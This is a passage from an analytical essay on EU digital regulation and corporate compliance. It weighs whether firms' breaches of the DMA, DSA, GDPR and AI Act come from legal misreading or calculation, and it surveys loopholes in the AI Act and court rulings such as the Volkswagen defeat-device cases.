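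Volkswagen made two arguments from the regulation's text. First, the ban protects the "emission control system", a term the regulation does not define. According to Autocar's *Dieselgate*, Volkswagen wanted to limit it to equipment "downstream" of the engine, which treats exhaust gases after the engine has produced them. That would exclude the valve, which works upstream. Second, the regulation makes an exception for devices needed to protect the engine against "damage or accident", and Volkswagen said this covered clogging.

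The Court rejected both arguments in December 2020. According to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), a law firm's summary, the Court read the ban broadly and the exception narrowly. Software that improves a car's performance in approval tests is a defeat device even if the improvement occasionally occurs on the road. The Court gave "accident" and "damage" their everyday sense of something sudden, which excludes the ageing and clogging of an engine in normal use. It also relied on the rule that judges read exceptions strictly and on the regulation's aim of reducing nitrogen oxides.

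Two British lawyers had already reached much the same conclusion in April 2020. One was the judge in the High Court of Justice's *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (2020), which dealt with claims by English and Welsh car owners. The other was Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union before it ruled, in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-693/18* (2020). Both had trained in the common law, and neither accepted the restrictive reading of the regulation that a German company defended.

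Software that detects a test is poor evidence of how anyone reads a statute, though. American rules define a defeat device in very similar words, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. A later dispute is better evidence. To repair the affected cars, Volkswagen installed new software, which the German vehicle authority approved. The new software kept the valve fully effective only within a "temperature window" of 15 to 33 °C outside. Volkswagen again said that this protected the engine.

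In *IR v Volkswagen AG* (2022), the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the temperature window was a defeat device too. The exception covers only immediate risks of damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. It cannot cover a device that has to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. The Court was applying the principle of effectiveness, and a European company lost even though its own regulator had agreed with it, much as Meta lost after the Irish regulator had accepted the contract ground.

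### Zalando and Booking

Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other sellers use its site through a partner programme. In April 2023 the Commission designated it a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status* puts Zalando's audience at more than 83 million people a month, well above the threshold of 45 million. Zalando put the figure at about 30 million. According to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*, Zalando argued that the Commission should exclude customers who bought only from Zalando itself, since the Act does not regulate a shop selling its own goods.

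This argument from the aim of the law was sensible, and the General Court accepted part of it in September 2025, agreeing that Zalando's own retail business is not an online platform. But the Act counts everyone exposed to the information a platform hosts, whether or not they buy anything. Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando could not tell which users had seen the partners' products, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. The judges also rejected its complaint about legal certainty. Zalando said it would appeal.

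A week later the same court ruled for Meta and TikTok on their supervisory fees, on a point of procedure. Zalando had lost because it lacked data, so neither result depended on where the company came from.

These cases are weak evidence of how well firms judge compliance. A company does not breach any duty by challenging its designation, and going to court costs little compared with years of extra obligations. Zalando may well have known its chances were modest.

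Booking.com comes closest to being a European gatekeeper, since its head office is in Amsterdam, though its parent is American. The Commission designated it in May 2024, and its duties under the DMA applied from that November. One of these, Article 5(3), plainly forbids a gatekeeper to stop hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. Booking.com removed the clauses that did this from its European contracts before the deadline. By July 2026 the Commission had not fined it under the DMA.

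Booking had previously fought hotels and national competition authorities over such clauses for more than a decade. In July 2024 the Spanish competition authority fined it €413 million for imposing unfair terms on hotels and restricting competing travel agencies. Its good record under the DMA is short and may owe a lot to Article 5(3), which leaves almost nothing to interpret.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its main operations in China. According to the popular explanation, American legal departments find the EU courts' method strange. A Chinese legal department should find it less strange, because China's Legislation Law requires the highest court's official interpretations to fit a statute's purpose, principles and original meaning.

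The Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the company sued in November. The General Court used an expedited procedure and decided within eight months (Pingen 2024, *DMA*). ByteDance passed the numerical thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, so the Act presumed that it was a gatekeeper. To rebut the presumption, a company needs arguments that "manifestly call [it] into question".

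ByteDance argued from the purpose of the DMA, saying that designating TikTok could defeat the Act's aim by protecting dominant companies from a newer competitor without an entrenched position (Business Day, *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label*, 2024). It also said that most of its market value came from China and so proved little about its importance in Europe.

The court rejected this argument. Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the court agreed TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since consolidated its position and had about half as many EU users as Facebook or Instagram. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* records that ByteDance's other two complaints, about its rights of defence and equal treatment, also failed. ByteDance had read the law by its purpose and still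 lost, largely because the text sets numerical thresholds and makes them hard to rebut. An adviser who had heard only that Brussels enforces the spirit of the law would have overrated ByteDance's chances.

ByteDance's record since then is mixed. It had paid no fine under the DMA by July 2026, and it settled two DSA cases while others continued. It has done badly on data protection. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data without verifying that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok had said during the inquiry that it did not store such data on servers in China, but corrected this in April 2025 after discovering that it had stored some there. That error had nothing to do with purposive interpretation.

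The other Chinese-owned firms do not help the theory either. Temu and AliExpress have each incurred a larger DSA fine than X.

### Microsoft's record beside Apple's

Microsoft has been a gatekeeper under the DMA for Windows and LinkedIn since September 2023, and by July 2026 it had paid no fine under the law. Its lawyers come from the same legal culture as Apple's. If that culture caused the breaches, Microsoft should have had similar trouble.

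Microsoft did have similar trouble twenty years ago. In 2004 the Commission used competition law to order it to sell a version of Windows without its media player and to give competitors the technical information their servers needed to work with Windows. The Commission rejected Microsoft's proposed name for the new version, "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition". Microsoft then sold this version at the same price as the full one, and hardly anyone bought it. Microsoft charged so much for the technical information that the Commission fined it another €899 million in 2008, which the General Court later cut to €860 million. In 2013 Microsoft paid €561 million because a Windows update had left out a browser choice screen the company had promised to show.

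More recently, Microsoft has tended to settle. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments to sell Office more cheaply without Teams, its workplace chat and video service, and closed the case without a fine.

Microsoft may have learned from experience, which would support a mild version of the popular explanation, that newcomers misjudge Brussels and learn from the fines. But Apple wasn't a newcomer in January 2024. It had already lost to the Dutch authority over payments in dating apps, and the Commission had been investigating its steering rules for music apps since 2020.

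Financial incentives explain the difference between Apple's and Microsoft's compliance at least as well as a better understanding of EU law does. Apple earns large profits from commission on app sales, while the DMA's duties for Windows and LinkedIn barely affect the business software and cloud services that earn most of Microsoft's money. This may change if the European Commission confirms its preliminary view that the DMA should cover Microsoft's cloud service. If Microsoft then starts to defend narrow readings of its duties, that would be evidence against the idea that it has understood EU law better.

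### Why a count of fines by nationality proves little

By July 2026 the three gatekeepers that the Commission had fined under the DMA were all American, but so were five of the seven gatekeepers. Three gatekeepers picked at random from the seven would all be American in 10 of 35 draws, or 29 per cent of the time. If Booking is counted as American because its parent is, the chance rises to 57 per cent. The record could therefore easily have arisen even if nationality had no effect.

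The companies also differ in ways that correlate with nationality. Two of the fined companies run the dominant app stores and two earn most of their revenue from advertising, so the DMA's most costly duties fall on them. European firms rarely meet the DMA's thresholds. The DMA would not apply to a mid-sized German app store even if it treated developers just as Apple does.

The DSA covers a slightly wider group. The first seventeen very large platforms, designated in April 2023, were thirteen American services, two Chinese-owned ones, Zalando and Booking.com. After the Zalando ruling, a Commission spokesperson said that the Act applies to all platforms, "including European ones like Zalando" (European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle*). Zalando's inclusion answers the complaint that the law covers only foreign firms, but one European company is too small a sample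 to show whether European firms comply better. The Commission has also opened cases against four pornography sites whose operating companies are in Cyprus and the Czech Republic, so the sample may grow.

Data protection law offers far more cases. Most GDPR fines go to European businesses, many of them small, but a few American companies and TikTok account for most of the money. The law firm CMS keeps a public list of the fines, but it does not show how many organisations complied, and it mixes very different offences. H&M, the Swedish clothing chain, paid €35.3 million in 2020 because managers in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses and family troubles, which would be unlawful under any method of interpretation.

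A useful study of firms by origin would need at least the following:

- A count of every company bound by the same duty, including those that regulators never investigated.
- Pairs of foreign and European companies with similar services, size, revenue at stake and years under the duty.
- The same regulator for both, since the Irish authority and its counterparts have read the GDPR differently.
- A separate record of breaches that turned on a disputed interpretation, leaving out lost data, missing paperwork and lies.
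- Court outcomes as well as fines.

Online advertising would be a good place to start the comparison, because European publishers and American platforms both had to decide in 2018 what counted as valid consent. Even there, size complicates the comparison, because Facebook is dominant and so faces a different legal test from a newspaper with a paywall.

### Experiments on letter and spirit

Psychologists have studied the more basic question of whether people from different countries read rules differently. The largest study, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022), was a survey experiment in 15 countries. Including its follow-up studies, it had 5,794 participants, both lay people and legal experts.

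The participants judged whether someone had broken a rule when the rule's words and purpose conflicted. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath test detects a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol breaks the law as written but doesn't defeat its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy defeats its purpose without breaking it as written.

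Overall, people relied more on a rule's words than on its purpose, though both mattered. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries, which Hannikainen attributes to how strongly people's moral view of an act affected their verdict, rather than to legal tradition. Legal experts were more literal than lay people. Leiden University (2022), where one of the researchers worked, adds that this held even when the literal answer conflicted with the lawyers' own moral judgment. In a separate game, rewarding two players for giving the same answer without communicating made them keep closer to the words, probably because people who disagree about what is right can still agree on what a sentence says.

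The popular explanation depends on literal reading being an American habit, but the experiments found it in many countries, and more of it among lawyers. European judges may be unusual in interpreting rules by their purpose.

Earlier experiments show that the balance depends heavily on the rule. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) reports five small online studies with American scenarios. One found that people do not apply even a speed limit literally. Its 81 participants imagined driving on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. Of those who imagined driving at 57, three quarters said it was illegal, but nobody thought they should get a ticket. At 87 miles per hour, 88 per cent thought they should.

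Another of these studies tests something closer to creative compliance. Sixty people read about a university that reserved parking spaces for cars with a disabled driver's licence plate. Half imagined being disabled but driving a friend's car without the plate, and 57 per cent of them said they deserved a ticket. The others imagined having the plate without being disabled, and 80 per cent of them said they had violated the law's intention, but only 33 per cent thought they deserved a ticket. As Garcia and colleagues stress, people can blame someone who has kept to the letter of a rule. But more people here would have punished the harmless breach of the wording, although with so few participants the difference could be chance.

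Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, had 119 people make quick decisions about eight rules, such as a ban on shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Participants saw a violation in 65 per cent of answers when a guest wore clean new shoes, which broke the rule's wording but not its purpose, and in 26 per cent when a barefoot guest stained the carpet, which defeated only the purpose. A second group of 124 people were asked whether the person had complied, and in 73 per cent of answers they accepted conduct that followed the wording but defeated the purpose. An executive with no legal training might easily judge compliance the same way.

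But companies deliberate over how to comply with the DMA. The people in these experiments gave their own verdict on a small rule whose purpose the researchers had stated in a sentence. A lawyer advising Apple has to predict what the Commission and the judges will decide about a law with several broad aims. A textualist can predict that perfectly well without agreeing with how they interpret the law, and large technology firms also employ European counsel to help.

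Experiments have also rarely studied people who apply law inside organisations, who respond to incentives, hierarchy and pressure to defer to superiors, according to the Experimental Philosophy Blog. Results can also depend on which scenarios are used. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested 115 people on old and newly written scenarios. They gave the rule's wording slightly less weight in the new ones, and so did the four AI models that took the same test.

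Researchers could test the claim directly by giving in-house lawyers in California, Berlin and Beijing the same unfamiliar EU duty and paying them for correctly predicting how the Court of Justice would apply it. If the Californians did clearly worse, even with a Brussels lawyer to consult, legal culture would start to look like a serious explanation.

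## Were the breaches mistakes or calculated choices?

A company can know exactly how the EU courts would read a duty and still decide to breach it. It may expect to earn more from the breach than it will pay in fines, or hope to bargain over what the duty requires. There are at least five competing explanations for the breaches, and each implies something different about how long a breach lasts and what ends it.

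| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legal misreading | The company changes course soon after the Commission corrects its reading, even if the change is expensive. |
| Profitable delay | The breach lasts while it pays, and ends when the penalties rise or the profit falls. |
| Real ambiguity | Companies from many countries dispute the duty and ask for guidance, and judges sometimes agree with them. |
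| Bargaining | The company opens with a low offer and improves it in steps, mostly when a decision is near. |
| Political pressure | The company holds out while Washington threatens the EU, and gives way when the threats fade. |

The explanations can overlap. A company may begin with an honest misreading, for example, and keep to it because correcting it would be expensive.

Google left its search measures unchanged for the sixteen months between the Commission's preliminary findings and the fine. Misunderstanding does little to explain this, but a company that understood the Commission and sincerely disagreed would behave the same way. EU courts do not review preliminary findings, so such a company has to maintain its position until the final decision before it can challenge the Commission in court. Outsiders can rarely tell sincere disagreement from calculation. Apple's internal documents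 from California are unusual because they show executives comparing the cost of each option.

### What earlier research suggests

In their 1991 article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, the sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan studied creative compliance by British companies that kept debt out of their published accounts. Company law defined a subsidiary mainly by who owned its shares and controlled its board. Advisers therefore designed companies that fell outside the definition but that the parent still controlled in practice, and the parent left their debts off its group balance sheet. The firms and their advisers were British, and they understood the purpose of their own country's law well enough to design around it.

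McBarnet and Whelan thought that literal interpretation encourages this conduct, because advisers can see from a precise definition what to avoid. But they doubted that a broader approach would cure it, because companies press for certainty, regulators respond with detailed guidance, and advisers then work around its wording.

*Adversarial Legalism* (2001), by the American political scientist Robert Kagan, suggests a subtler cultural explanation. Kagan described an American style of government that settles policy through lawyers, lawsuits and heavy penalties, whereas officials in Western Europe rely more on negotiation and expert judgment. A company used to the American style might understand the statute but misjudge the regulator, treating the Commission's reading as the other side's opening argument and responding with its own.

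This fits some of Apple's conduct, but adversarial legalism may no longer be especially American. In *Eurolegalism* (2011), R. Daniel Kelemen argued that the EU was developing its own version. The interviews by Feasey and colleagues suggest that the Commission brought some of it to the DMA. Many of its staff came from its competition department, and some interviewees complained of lengthy formal requests for information and a very legalistic approach. The gatekeepers, too, were probably more familiar with European competition proceedings than with the continuous dialogue between a telecoms regulator and the companies it supervises.

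In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explained that legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, while enforcers decide what a standard requires afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Standards are easier to write, but their application is harder to predict. The DMA applies both to the same app store, since "free of charge" looks like a rule and "effective" is plainly a standard.

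Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in a 1986 article that a company unsure what the law requires may do more than it has to if the penalty is large, but less if the penalty is modest and the company has a fair chance of escaping it. Ambiguity and calculation are therefore hard to separate as causes of a breach, because an unclear duty also makes it more attractive to risk breaking the law.

### An offer that is also a breach

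The DMA's legislators expected gatekeepers to discuss the details of Article 6 with the Commission, but not those of Article 5. According to *The Iterative Nature of Digital Regulation*, by van den Boom, Hinck and colleagues, companies have negotiated under both. Each gatekeeper presents its compliance measures as a "first offer". The Commission accepts some, rejects others and waits for better ones, while app developers and competitors tell it what does not work.

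On this account, full compliance on the first day was never realistic. Nobody can define a fair and contestable market as a fixed state, and the companies had six months to undo positions they had built over decades. Van den Boom and colleagues say that a gatekeeper breaks the law when its steps are too small or go in the wrong direction. They admit that this view makes the law much less certain.

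If they are right, a poor first offer may be a negotiating tactic rather than an error. But the DMA contains no period for negotiation, and every month an inadequate offer stays in force counts towards the length of the breach. Under Britain's digital markets law, the competition authority has to consult the company and its business users before it imposes a requirement, so most of the bargaining happens before a breach is possible.

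Google's conduct looks more like bargaining than confusion. It says it submitted more than 40 compliance solutions under Article 6(5) alone, PPC Land reports, while maintaining in its compliance reports that it already complied. In February 2026, with a fine approaching, it planned to test showing competing hotel, flight and restaurant search services by default. Meta followed a similar pattern with its advertising choices, making each addition when the previous version had become risky to keep.

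The Commission sometimes rewards delay. When it specified how Apple must share iPhone notifications with other companies' devices, it said Apple could and should have started the work earlier. But as Feasey and colleagues point out, it still gave Apple until June 2026 to finish.

A company with an honest doubt about Article 6 can ask for a specification decision instead of proposing minimal compliance. No gatekeeper had done so by early 2025, which may suggest calculation, but Feasey and colleagues suggest some innocent reasons. A gatekeeper might expect the Commission to refuse, or fear that a formal request would look like a breakdown of the informal talks. A less innocent reason is that it might expect a more favourable answer in private.

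### The companies' side

The complaint about late guidance has a good deal of support. Japan's competition authority adopted guidelines on its similar smartphone law before companies had to comply, while the Commission declined to do the same for the DMA. Feasey and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- The Commission thinks that some of the duties explain themselves.
- Its competition lawyers are used to rejecting proposals until an acceptable one arrives.
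- Its staff may lack a clear framework for weighing one aim against another.
- It may fear that companies want guidance early so that they can hold it to an answer it gave while poorly informed.

The first and last of these are defensible, but a company can hardly be blamed for misjudging a test that officials had not yet worked out. The Commission also opened its first cases in the month the duties took effect, which left little time for corrections.

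Many of the app developers and other business users in the same study disagreed with the gatekeepers. They thought the law's demands were relatively clear, or at least that some of the gatekeepers' compliance measures plainly fell short. They have an interest in saying so, but even they found the Commission more reluctant to give guidance on prices than on technical matters, and prices are what Apple and Google have argued about most.

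Independent scholars also partly confirm the complaint about moving demands. Van den Boom and colleagues write that the Commission may tighten its aims over time, so compliance in 2025 need not mean the same as compliance in 2027. That is a reasonable way to open a market gradually, but it is also what the companies mean by moving goalposts. Some doubt remains even after a formal decision. In CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the Google search fine, industry groups welcomed the decision but said it left unresolved "how compliance will work in practice".

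Conflicts with privacy and security are harder to assess, because a company can cite them sincerely and still benefit from them. The Commission accepts that some are real. In Meta's case, it treated the need to comply with both the DMA and the GDPR as a reason to reduce the fine. Before telling Google to share search data with competing search engines, it opened a specification procedure to work out, among other things, how Google should anonymize the data (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026)).

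Apple's new Siri is a more doubtful case. In 2026 Apple said it would delay Siri AI in the EU because of the DMA. According to Markeviciute, the Commission replied that nothing in the DMA prevented a launch. It said Apple had failed to find a way to open the iPhone to competing assistants while meeting EU privacy and security standards, and had simply asked for an exemption.

Apple delayed Siri in Europe and gave up whatever the feature would have earned there. If fines were only a cost of doing business, it could have launched on its own terms and waited for the penalty. The delay could mean that the technical conflict is real and that Apple takes the duty seriously. It could also be a bargaining move, since European customers who go without the feature may blame Brussels. Markeviciute observes that the delay turned the DMA into a consumer issue.

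### When delay pays

Since Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, economists have often treated lawbreaking as a comparison of gains with expected penalties. For a gatekeeper that is deciding whether to put off compliance, the rule is roughly this:

**extra profit per month × months of delay > expected fine + expected periodic penalties + expected damages + legal costs**

A firm profits from delaying compliance if the delay earns it more than the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

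In the Google search case, the Commission fined Google €460 million for a breach that had lasted about 28 months, or roughly €16 million a month. Under the rule, if Google had known in March 2024 that it would pay this fine and nothing else, it would have gained from favouring its own services as long as doing so added more than €16 million a month to its profit. That threshold is about 0.06 per cent of Alphabet's worldwide turnover, which averaged almost €30 billion a month in 2025.

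That sum leaves out a lot, including the extra profit Google made from giving its hotel, flight and shopping boxes a favoured position. Nobody outside Google knows how much that profit was in the EU, and the Commission did not estimate the harm to competitors. A regulator that doesn't have to prove effects can act sooner, but it then lacks the figure it needs to set a fine above the company's gain.

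The calculation also relies on hindsight. In March 2024 nobody had yet paid a fine under the DMA, and the maximum fine for Alphabet was in the tens of billions of euros. Even a 5 per cent chance of a fine at the eventual maximum of €35.6 billion would have added nearly €1.8 billion to the expected cost, almost four times what Google paid. A cautious finance director might have decided against delay on those numbers.

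Damages may matter more than the fine. According to PPC Land, a Stockholm judgment in favour of Klarna Technologies over harm to comparison shopping cost Google £950 million. If the DMA breach led to claims of that size, the threshold would rise to about €55 million a month. Google would also have to pay its lawyers and, during an appeal, either pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee.

Once a gatekeeper has received three non-compliance decisions within eight years, the Commission can investigate it for systematic non-compliance and may impose structural remedies, which can include selling part of the business. Google received two such decisions on the same day, so a third would put it at risk of these remedies as well as a fine.

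However, a breach will not necessarily lead to a decision. The Commission depends heavily on complaints, and Feasey and colleagues found that some business users feared retaliation from the gatekeepers they rely on. A breach that hurts only small developers may therefore go unreported for a long time.

Periodic penalties could quickly change the result. At the maximum rate of 5 per cent of average daily turnover, Alphabet would owe about €49 million a day, and ten days would cost more than the whole search fine. But these penalties do not start automatically when the 60-day deadline passes, because the Commission must first adopt another decision. Johannes Reck, who runs the travel-booking company GetYourGuide, wants "recurring fines that make compliance the better deal" (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*).

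The fines so far are too small to rule out calculation as a motive, but none of this shows that anyone at Google did the calculation. The numbers would be just as favourable if the company had sincerely believed it was complying.

### Why the fines have been so low

Competition fines start from the sales that the infringement affected and rise with each year it lasted. The DMA sets only a maximum fine and a few factors for the Commission to consider: gravity, duration and recurrence. In the search case, PPC Land reports, the Commission found no aggravating circumstances. It did not count the 2017 shopping fine, imposed under competition law, as recurrence because this was Alphabet's first decision under the DMA.

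Every company fined so far has benefited from the argument that the rules are new, which should get weaker as decisions accumulate. Fines must also be proportionate, and the Commission may prefer a modest fine that is likely to survive an appeal. The maximum fine is partly meant for worse cases than these.

Meta's breach lasted about eight months, Apple's more than thirteen and Google's search breach about 28, yet each fine came to 0.13 or 0.14 per cent of the company's yearly turnover. The fines work out at about €25 million per month of breach for Meta, €37 million for Apple and €16 million for Google, so the longest breach drew the lowest fine per month. Three fines are a small sample, and the breaches differed in gravity, but a company would have little reason to think from these fines that an extra year of delay costs much.

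Feasey and colleagues worry about this sort of regularity. They write that if companies can always predict the regulator's response, they can do just enough to avoid a fine and delay full compliance for as long as possible. They want the Commission to remain somewhat unpredictable, but also to give clearer guidance on what compliance means. These aims are compatible because a company can know what the law requires without being able to predict the penalty for breaking it.

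The Commission can choose to set fines for deterrence. In March 2024, three days before the DMA's duties took effect, it fined Apple €1.8 billion under competition law for restricting what music-streaming apps could tell their users. Nearly all of that was a lump sum, which the Commission added because its usual method gave a figure too small to deter a company of Apple's size. Thirteen months later, it fined Apple €500 million for steering restrictions that covered every kind of app. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the music case concerned many more years of conduct, but the Commission clearly set the larger fine to change Apple's behaviour.

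### Pressure from Washington

The American government has treated the DMA as a trade barrier. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, reportedly blamed it for "90% of the problems" in trade talks with the EU. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that lawmakers wanted an investigation into the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section lets the president tax imports from countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

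The Commission fined Google two days later, while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026)). The Commission's competition chief spoke of a duty to defend the rule of law, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026).

President Trump responded the next day by announcing an investigation into EU trade practices. He said the penalties against American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A Google spokesperson said the company appreciated the administration's engagement.

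The trade representative's office, USTR (2026), gave excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not digital rules, as the ground for the tariffs that the United States proposed in November. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) confirms that the EU is one of the 14. Digital rules may still have influenced the choice of targets.

The threats may have delayed the Google decision. The DMA sets a target of 12 months for a non-compliance decision, and this one took 28. Press reports said the Commission had held back because of how Trump might react. A senior EU official denied that the timing was connected to tariffs, and Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, called the cases complicated. Kirkwood concludes that the reason for the delay remains unclear.

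The Commission opened its cases against Google and Meta on 25 March 2024 and decided Meta's in 13 months. It sent Meta preliminary findings in July 2024 but did not send Google any until March 2025. Most of that gap had opened before Trump returned to office in January 2025, so Google's case was already slower, perhaps because it covered nine services. After sending preliminary findings, the Commission took sixteen months to decide Google's case and less than ten to decide Meta's. Political caution could explain some of that difference, but so could the testing of new search pages.

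Google's search fine was about the same share of turnover as Apple's and Meta's, so the threats of July 2026 did not visibly reduce it. But the Commission imposed all of its DMA fines during Trump's second term. Pressure from Washington could have kept all of them low, and there are no earlier DMA fines to compare them with.

There is less evidence that the companies relied on Washington to protect them. Meta agreed to change the advertising choices it offers users in December 2025, well into the dispute. Apple announced new terms for European developers in August 2026, only weeks after Trump promised to reverse the fines. Apple would have had less reason to give way then if it had expected him to succeed.

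## Where can a company keep to the AI Act's words and miss its purpose?

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the AI Act has a much shorter enforcement record than the DMA. But anyone can search the AI Act's text for the kind of gap that Apple found in Article 5(4) of the DMA.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for tactics that save a company money and comply with the letter of the Act but go against its intent. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, which is much the same as creative compliance. They sort the tactics by how much of the Act a company escapes. A company can arrange its product so that the Act does not apply. It can accept that the Act applies but claim an exemption, such as those for research and for open-source models. It can also accept most of the Act but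 steer its product, or itself, into a category with lighter duties.

Yew and colleagues admit that they found little such conduct to document because the Act was new. They derived the tactics from its text and from analogies, many of them American, in other fields. Their taxonomy therefore shows what companies might try, without establishing whether a court would accept it. One analogy concerns seed producers who escaped the rules on genetically modified crops by causing mutations with radiation and chemicals. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar gap in 2018. It left the older methods exempt, as the legislators had intended, but refused to extend the exemption to newer techniques, relying partly on a recital about safety records.

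### A recruiter who approves everything

Suppose an employer in Berlin hires a Canadian firm to screen job applicants. Software in Toronto ranks them, and a recruiter there approves the ranking unchanged. Yew and colleagues call this sort of reviewer a human "veneer". The firm then sends the shortlist to Berlin.

The firm might argue that its software is not an AI system, but this argument is weak even on the Act's wording. The Act's definition requires some autonomy, and software whose rankings have no effect until a person approves them arguably has none. But the same definition lists "recommendations" among an AI system's outputs. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which would make little sense if having an overseer took a system outside the Act.

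The firm has a better argument about territory. The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Canadian firm has placed nothing on that market, but Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign companies where the system's output is "used in the Union". The firm could argue that its recruiter used the output in Toronto and that only a human decision reached Berlin.

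The purposive answer comes from Recital 22, under which this rule exists to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation" and to protect people in the EU. Its example is an EU business that contracts work out to a company abroad. In 2023, the Court of Justice rejected a comparable argument from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA said it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. The Court held that a score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, partly because a narrower reading would make the rule easy to circumvent. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Canadian firm's case would probably depend on how often the recruiter changed anything.

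### An open-source label

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, under a licence it calls open. The licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, as Meta's Llama licences have done. On a literal reading, the developer could claim the Act's open-source exemption by arguing that the Act does not define "free and open-source" and that almost everyone can use the model. The purposive answer is that the exemption is meant to reward developers for contributing to research and growth, and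 this one has shut out its largest competitors.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow a purposive reading. They disqualify a licence that restricts use based on the number of users or limits it to research or non-commercial purposes, but they allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

The Commission's reading goes further than Article 53(2), which does not mention money. Relying on a recital, the Commission denies the exemption to developers who charge for commercial use, or who host the model only on their own site and show advertisements there. It also denies it to developers who collect users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. A developer could object that a recital can't add a condition to an article. The Commission could reply that the article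 says "free" and that courts read exceptions strictly. That reply is convincing about prices but less so about personal data.

Another tactic that Yew and colleagues describe may still work. A developer could openly release a model that needs hardware so expensive that hardly anyone can run it. The guidelines require the developer to publish the technical means needed to use the model, but not to make them affordable.

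### An essay marker sold as a general assistant

From December 2027, AI systems that evaluate students' learning will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid these by presenting its product as general-purpose AI with education as one of many uses.

Calling a chatbot "general-purpose" doesn't settle how the Act classifies it. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model is also an AI system, and the rules for models apply in addition to those for systems. Its classification depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) takes from the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the company's sales staff show teachers how to mark essays with it, then marking essays is part of its intended purpose even on a literal reading.

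A company that never mentions schools is in a stronger position. Under Article 25, a school that puts a general system to a high-risk use can become its provider. The original company must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave a school with duties it cannot perform. Purposive interpretation may not help the school much, since the legislators wrote this exception and kept it when they revised the article in 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

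### No general anti-circumvention clause

The AI Act has no provision like Article 13 of the DMA, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not add one. Recital 22 supports a broad reading of Article 2(1)(c), but it creates no duty and does not concern open-source labels or lighter categories.

The closest equivalent is in Article 80, which allows fines for a provider that misclassified a system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. This applies where the provider relied on an exception for systems that pose little risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The authority must establish the company's aim, which the Commission need not do under the DMA's clause on undermining compliance.

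One recital in the 2026 amendments also says that the regulator, the AI Office, may not use its more general powers to get round the limits on its specific ones.

The legislators have made formal compliance easier in at least one place. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

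Without a general clause, regulators will have to rely more on purposive interpretation and the doctrine of abuse of law. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, translated parts of the Act into formal logic and found vague expressions in many places, which regulators will have to interpret. The popular explanation may therefore fit the AI Act better than the DMA, which states explicitly that formal compliance is not enough.

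### Just under 10^25 operations

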